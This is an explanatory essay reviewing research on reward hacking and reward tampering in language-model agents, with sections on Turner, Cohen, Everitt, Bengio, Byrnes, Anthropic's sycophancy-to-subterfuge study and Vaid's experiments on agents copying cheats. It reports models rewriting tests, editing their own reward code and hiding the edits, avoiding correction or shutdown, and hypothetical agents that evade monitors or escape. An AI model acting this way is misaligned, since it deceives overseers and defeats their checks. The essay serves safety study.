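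Developers can read and alter a model's internal state as it works. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3.5-27B in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. They gave it programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. Another model marked the passages in which Qwen was cheating and those in which it explicitly declined to cheat. Meek and colleagues compared Qwen's internal activations in the two sets of passages and calculated a direction, v, from declining toward cheating.

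They then used this direction to set a limit. At each step of the model's reasoning, a program measured how far the internal state h extended in the direction v. If this distance, p, exceeded a threshold τ, the program removed the excess:

h ← h − max(0, p − τ)v

For example, if τ is 2 and p is 5, the program subtracts 3 units of v. If p is 1, the program changes nothing. An unselective method would push the state away from cheating by the same amount at every step, even when the model showed no sign of cheating.

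Without intervention, the model cheated on 27% of the impossible problems and solved 75% of the ordinary ones. Limiting the internal state reduced cheating to 3% or less without a significant loss of ability. Meek and colleagues got the best result by optimizing a direction for this purpose and adding it at every step. The model then never cheated in the test and solved 82% of the ordinary problems.

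The direction seems to represent something broader than cheating on tests. Meek and colleagues had the model write short stories in which the main character faced an awkward question. Pushing the model's state toward cheating made the character lie more often, and pushing it the other way made the character more honest, though the effect was smaller. Developers who use such a direction may therefore change more than they intend.

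These results are impressive for a method that doesn't change the model's parameters, but they come from a single model. Meek and colleagues did nearly as well with a much simpler method. When they put a list of principles against reward hacking in the prompt, the model cheated on only 2% of the impossible problems. They expect such instructions to lose their effect over long tasks, which would be a good reason to prefer steering.

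Steering also restrains cheating without removing whatever tendency to cheat the model has learned. Developers could instead use the internal measurement as a penalty during training, as Wu and Tang did with a similar direction, but the model might then learn to evade the measurement.

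## Can an agent tamper with its reward without ever having been rewarded for it?

Clearing a counter, catching a child's hand and running a grader from a protected copy all rest on the assumption that a behavior occurs because something reinforced it. If so, an agent that has never been rewarded for tampering should have no reason to tamper.

But reinforcement only strengthens what an agent already does. The coding model rewrote its tests in 1% of its attempts before any rewrite had earned a reward, and the policy-gradient update can't explain that 1%. Sometimes the first instance is chance variation, as when a pigeon happens to raise its head. Behavior analysts also recognize that generalization, imitation and rule-following can lead an individual to do something effective that it has never been reinforced for doing.

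### Acting without a history of reinforcement

A dog that has learned to take food from a kitchen counter may take it from a picnic table the first time it sees one. This is *generalization*, in which a behavior reinforced in one situation also occurs in similar ones. Generalization can also extend to similar actions, so a dog that has learned to paw open a cupboard may try to open a drawer.

People can learn a behavior by watching someone else do it. In an experiment Bandura published in 1965, children watched a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. Those who saw the adult punished copied the attacks less than other children did. When the experimenter offered rewards for showing what the adult had done, the difference disappeared. The children had learned the behavior in either case, and the adult's punishment had affected only whether they performed it. Behavior analysts usually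 add that a child who has often been rewarded for copying people will also copy acts that have never been rewarded.

People can also act on a description of consequences they have never experienced. Someone who reads that a fence is electrified keeps away from it without first getting a shock. Skinner called this *rule-governed behavior*, where a rule is a description of a contingency, and contrasted it with behavior that consequences have shaped directly. People have presumably been reinforced for following rules, since heeding warnings tends to keep them out of trouble, but that reinforcement was for following rules in general rather than for avoiding electric fences.

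An agent with foresight doesn't even need to be given a rule. It can work out from what it already knows that an untried action would bring more reward, and take the action for that reason. These exceptions may matter more for language models than for dogs, because models have read a great deal about graders, rewards and machines that cheat.

### Turner: reward need not become the goal

An agent could foresee that tampering would raise its reward and still not do it, because it might not care about reward. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, made this argument in the essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022).

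In Turner's example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever in the AI led to the trash going in, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. The AI may later learn that the button changes its behavior, but training has never strengthened any tendency to seek those changes, so it has no obvious reason to seize the button. It might even avoid doing so if it wants the trash put away, because it can predict that pressing the button would turn it into an AI that presses buttons instead. Turner thinks people mostly leave addictive drugs alone for a similar reason.

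Turner argues, against a common objection, that training can select for high reward without producing agents that want reward. Turner's analogy is evolution, which selected for reproductive success and produced people who care about many other things. If the only way to get reward is to reach a red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for getting reward.

The argument fits the policy-gradient update well, because the update changes the policy without requiring the policy to represent reward. But Turner limited the essay to methods of this kind, which don't plan by searching through predicted outcomes. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on an AI forum, cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

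Turner had argued that an agent would learn about reward too late for reward-seeking to become its main goal. In a later essay, he concedes that this doesn't hold for language models, which are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. A model can therefore think about getting a high reward in its first rollout, and if the attempt succeeds, the update can strengthen that thought along with everything else the model did. He adds that a model may have learned the stereotype that clever AIs chase reward, and may act it out.

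He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce what he calls a reward optimizer. To prove him wrong, a system that can't both complete the task and get more reward would have to choose the reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. It would also have to influence the reward signal itself, for example by editing the reward function, rather than find an unintended solution to the task. Under this test, most of what people call reward hacking doesn't count against his prediction.

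Readers of *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* disagreed about how much that distinction matters. One suggested that models such as o3 try to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people intended, even if they wouldn't overwrite the reward itself. Another pointed out that the two kinds of agent behave almost identically until one of them can access the reward value in memory, and that a released model usually has no such value to overwrite. A third replied that developers who expected a true reward optimizer would put more effort into securing the reward function.

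The third reader seems right about training, but the first reader's point is more worrying in practice. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested broke its promise far more often when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing tasks. A model can be this responsive to what it expects will score well without aiming at the number in memory.

### Cohen: the message and what it stands for

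Turner's argument doesn't cover an agent that chooses among plans by predicting how much reward each will bring. Such an agent can tamper with its reward without having done so before, just as a chess program can find a checkmate it has never played.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyze an idealized agent that must learn its goal from the rewards it receives. Suppose a technician reads the agent's reports and types 1 into a terminal whenever a report is good. The agent could conclude that its goal is to write good reports or to have a 1 arrive from the terminal. Both hypotheses fit everything it has seen.

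The agent might try to find out which hypothesis is true by typing a 1 itself. A 1 then arrives, as the second hypothesis predicts. But this is also consistent with the first hypothesis, since a forged message can arrive without a good report. According to Cohen and colleagues, no observation can refute the hypothesis that the goal is the message itself. An agent that gives this hypothesis enough weight has reason to take control of the terminal, even if it has never touched the terminal before.

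This is a strong argument against relying on more training examples to correct the agent, because honest examples fit both hypotheses equally well. It is a weaker guide to which hypothesis a particular agent will favor, and a network trained by policy gradients may not form any hypotheses about what its reward means. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a news item about the work, gives the further conclusion that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy. Cohen asks whether researchers can design agents that avoid those assumptions.

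### Everitt: judging plans by the current reward function

Changing how a planner scores its plans can remove its reason to tamper. A standard agent predicts the reward it will observe later, so it scores a plan that changes the reward function by the rewards the changed function would give. Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative, which they trace to Schmidhuber, where the agent scores every future outcome with its current reward function.

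In the earlier grid with two rocks and one diamond, the current reward function mistakenly rewards rocks (+1) and penalizes diamonds (−1). The table compares three plans, counting only the objects in the goal area at the end.

| Plan | Score by the later reward function | Score by the current reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the diamond value to +1, then deliver everything | 3 | 1 |
| Change nothing and deliver the two rocks | 2 | 2 |
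| Get corrected by the user, then deliver the diamond | 1 | −1 |

A standard agent chooses the first plan. An agent that judges plans by its current reward function chooses the second, because flipping the value would only lead it to deliver a diamond, which that function counts as a loss. It therefore has no reason to tamper. Turner's trash collector leaves the button alone for much the same reason.

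Unfortunately, the same reasoning also leads the agent to avoid being corrected. Its current function ranks the third plan lowest, so the agent will walk around the user and keep delivering rocks. Everitt and colleagues offer a variant that, at each step, plans as though it would use its current function for all its later actions, whatever happens to that function. To this agent, meeting the user seems to make no difference, so it neither seeks nor avoids the meeting. In the grid, it goes past the user, gets corrected, and delivers the diamond as the designers intended.

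The choice between the two versions depends on whether designers care more about protecting the reward function from accidents or about being able to change it. Both versions also rely on assumptions that may fail, such as that changing the reward function doesn't directly affect the world. This assumption could fail if other agents can inspect the function, because an agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate.

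A third design treats the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed goal that the agent doesn't fully know. If the agent trusts the user, it visits them as soon as possible to learn what to collect. It has no reason to falsify the evidence, because a false correction wouldn't change the goal. But it may want the evidence too much, and Everitt and colleagues mention that such an agent could forcefully interrogate its user.

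Any of this is hard to apply to today's language models, mainly because they don't contain a separate planner whose scoring rule developers can replace. The remedy is a way to build an agent that plans with an explicit reward function, but it doesn't include a method for training an agent by policy gradients to reason this way.

### Bengio's bear

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a bear cub that learns tricks because its trainer rewards it with fish. When the cub has grown into a grizzly, it realizes it can take the fish from the trainer's hands, and from then on it has little reason to perform.

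An AI that never had a chance to tamper with its reward during training might still do so later. At first, it may associate reward with doing what people ask. Once it understands computers well enough, it may notice that every past success ended with a high value written to the same place in memory. It could then conclude that writing a high value there directly would earn it reward on any task, including tasks it can't do. Bengio and colleagues add that people would presumably stop such an AI if they noticed, so it would have a reason to hide its intentions and avoid being switched off until it could tamper safely.

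Their best point is that good behavior in training is weak evidence that an agent won't tamper with its reward later. A cub that doesn't take fish by force may be well trained, or it may be too small to do so. As an AI becomes more capable, it understands the reward mechanism better and is more able to reach it, so the evidence from training becomes less relevant just when developers need it most.

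But the bear, like the dog at the counter, is taking real food instead of tampering with a reward signal. It has been eating fish and grabbing things all its life, so its first theft from the trainer could be generalization as easily as foresight. The bear also already wants fish, whereas a model trained by policy gradients may not want anything comparable.

Bengio and colleagues assume that a trained agent keeps trying to maximize the reward it expects, even after release. Turner objects to this assumption, and says it is wrong to claim that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers by definition. The objection seems correct. Even if tampering is the best way to get reward, a given agent may not be looking for the best way to get reward. But the objection leaves open whether some training runs will produce an agent that is.

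### Byrnes: a taste of the reward, and getting caught

In *Reward button alignment*, the researcher Steven Byrnes imagines an AI whose reward comes from a button on the wall. He argues that the AI won't want the button pressed until it has been rewarded that way a few times. Telling it about the button isn't enough, just as people don't become addicted to a drug by hearing that it exists.

Once an agent has received a reinforcer, it may need very little practice to find a new way to get it. Someone who has had one delicious meal at a restaurant can book a table, work out a new bus route and get back there, although nothing has ever reinforced that sequence of actions. Similarly, a dog that has eaten roast from its bowl could work out how to open the refrigerator. On this account, an agent must have received the reinforcer before, though not necessarily for tampering.

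Byrnes describes an AI that works somewhat like a brain, with a learned sense of which situations are good and an ability to plan toward them. It would also see the button pressed just before each reward. A language model whose score goes only to the training code has no such experience to remember. A reader of *Reward button alignment* objected that people addicted to drugs often want to stop wanting them, so a clever AI might try to get rid of its own desire for the button. Byrnes replied that people want this because the drug competes with their other motives, and that his proposal removes the AI's other motives beforehand.

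Byrnes also argues that rewards based only on observed behavior will teach an agent to avoid getting caught. If a grader penalizes every lie it detects, but some lies go undetected and earn reward, the agent gets the most reward by lying only when nobody will notice. Catching the agent in staged temptations wouldn't necessarily help, because it might learn to recognize the staging. Byrnes compares the agent to a prisoner who has been punished for several escape attempts but will still walk out if a riot leaves the gate open.

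The experiments by Wong and colleagues support part of this, since their models learned the kinds of hack that a detector missed. But Byrnes expects such an agent to do much more, such as copying itself onto the internet and seizing resources, once it is sure it won't be caught. To do that, the agent would have to generalize from small undetected offenses to very large ones that training has never rewarded.

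Critics can reply that monitors don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't exploit them systematically. They can also argue that training rewards fairly short tasks, so a scheme that would take years to succeed is never rewarded. Byrnes answers the second point by noting that people pursue plans longer than any they have ever completed. Trained networks may not extend their small offenses into longer schemes in this way, and some experiments have begun to test whether they do.

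### From flattery to tampering

The best-known early demonstration is Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), by Denison and colleagues. They trained a language model in a series of environments where it could earn reward by gaming the task in increasingly serious ways. In the first environment, it could echo a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished.

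The last environment gave the model access to a version of its own code, including the part that determined its reward. Although the model never trained there, it edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and in 7 of these it also altered a file to hide the edit. A version trained only to be helpful never tried to tamper in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so chance can't explain the difference.

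Training on mild exploits could take an agent from almost never tampering with its reward to doing so rarely, even if tampering has never been rewarded. Suppose that one parameter affects all exploits and a second affects only the mild one. At first, the agent uses the mild exploit in 1% of attempts (log-odds of −4.6) and tampers with its reward in one in a million (log-odds of −13.8). Training raises the log-odds of the mild exploit by 9.2, until the agent uses it 99% of the time. If the two parameters share this change equally, the log-odds of tampering rise by 4.6, to −9.2, which is a probability of about one in 10,000. Tampering is still rare, but it is about a hundred times more common than before.

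Retraining the model not to be sycophantic greatly reduced tampering but didn't eliminate it. This also fits the idea that milder and more serious exploits share some of their causes, since removing the mildest one should then remove only part of what they share. General training to be helpful, honest and harmless made no significant difference to tampering.

Turner thinks the rarity of tampering supports his view, since the model nearly always left an obviously editable reward alone. That rarity does suggest that reward wasn't the model's main goal. But at the observed rate, a developer who runs a task a million times should still expect more than a thousand cases, and the comparison with the other version shows that training caused the tampering.

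We can't tell from the experiment whether the model foresaw a higher reward. The researchers had told it that it was in training and given it a private scratchpad for planning, so it could have worked this out. But it may have edited the code because editing files to look better had worked before. Anthropic stressed how artificial the setup was and made no claim about what the models then in use would do in realistic situations.

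*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) trained several models to imitate about a thousand harmless examples of an assistant gaming the scoring of a short task, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The models then exploited scoring methods they hadn't seen in training. They preferred less knowledgeable graders when they had a choice, and when they could write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave them a high reward. GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in other ways, such as trying to avoid being shut down.

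None of these models had earned a reward for an exploit. But imitation during training isn't as different from reinforcement as it is for a child. The usual update for imitating an example is

θ ← θ + α ∇ log π(a | s)

This is the policy-gradient update with R − b equal to 1, except that the model being trained didn't produce the action a. Imitating another model's exploit therefore changes the parameters in the same way as trying the exploit and being rewarded for it. A developer who has kept every exploit from earning reward may still, in effect, have reinforced some by including them in the training examples.

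### Copying a teammate's cheat

Imitation can also occur without any change to the parameters. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents whose training was already finished. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. It was told not to change the tests or write special code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test by breaking these rules, usually by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

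When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then showed agents a file of their teammates' submissions. The file labeled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The following comparisons, most of them from separate experiments with the same OpenAI model, help explain why.

| What the agents saw | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
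|---|---|---|
| A working cheat, shown to lone agents with no source | 7% | 20% |
| A note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| A statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted, with no cheat to copy | 6% | 44% |

The first row suggests that part of the effect comes from learning a method, since an agent that sees working code doesn't have to invent its own. The second suggests that approval also matters. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw the cheats also cheated. Like the children who saw the adult punished, these agents had still seen how to do it.

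The third row is the closest parallel to rule-governed behavior. The agents had nothing to imitate and had experienced no consequences, but many of them acted on a single sentence describing what led to acceptance, even though their instructions prohibited what they did. The comparison is imperfect because the agents with the sentence worked alone and those without it worked in teams. But lone agents without it cheated in only 7% of cases in the first experiment, so the sentence probably accounts for most of the difference. It may have worked as a description of consequences or as a hint that the prohibition didn't matter, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

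The effects mostly disappeared with the conversation, because the agents' parameters never changed. When agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, with no teammates' work to look at, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The model Anthropic trained, by contrast, kept its tendency in every new conversation.

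Not every model imitated the cheating, either. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may reflect differences in training. But another team, cited by Vaid, found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so it would be a mistake to credit one company's methods in general.

A warning from an honest teammate helped much more when nobody had approved the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat and 82% copied an accepted one. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case in a working group of agents. One agent found a way to redefine the symbols in mathematical statements so that unproven conjectures became trivially true. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found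 them while looking for good techniques.

### What would count as foresight

None of these results clearly demonstrates an agent that tampered because it worked out that tampering would bring more reward.

| Result | What came before the behavior | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward tampering in Anthropic's model | Rewards for milder exploits | Generalization | Whether the model expected more reward |
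| *School of Reward Hacks* | Training on examples of exploits | Imitation, then generalization | The same |
| Agents that saw a teammate's cheat | No training in the experiment | Imitation | How much was due to method and how much to approval |
| Agents told only what gets accepted | No training in the experiment | Something like rule-following | Whether the sentence acted as a rule or as permission |

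Vaid's agents also had no reward to gain, and most of them gamed a test without changing whatever computed the result. All the models had presumably learned in earlier training that passing tests is good, so even their rule-following had some history of reinforcement, as people's does.

An experiment on foresight would have to exclude these other explanations. Researchers could begin with a model trained only on tasks with protected graders, and filter exploits out of its examples. They could then train two copies on invented documents about the system that scores them, as Højmark and colleagues did, except that no document would say that editing a file raises the reward. For the first copy, one document might say that the grader multiplies each score by a number called the scale, and another that the scale is stored in file A. The second copy's documents would say that it is stored in file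 B.

Both copies would then get a task in which they could edit either file. Editing the right one would raise the reward but leave the task undone. If the first copy edited only file A and the second only file B, neither habit nor a general tendency to edit files would explain the difference. Each copy would have had to combine two facts to find an action that had never been rewarded. If the copies reliably chose that action over finishing the task, and did so in varied situations, they would also come close to meeting Turner's test.

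The model could still be imitating stories about AIs that seize their rewards. Turner therefore proposes a second, stricter prediction, under which such a result would count only if, for instance, researchers could replicate it in a model that had never read about AI. That would be expensive, and such a model might not understand the documents. A cheaper check would be to vary how much reward the model could gain by tampering. A model that wanted the reward should tamper more when it had more to gain, whereas one imitating stories should tamper about as often for a tiny gain as for a large one.
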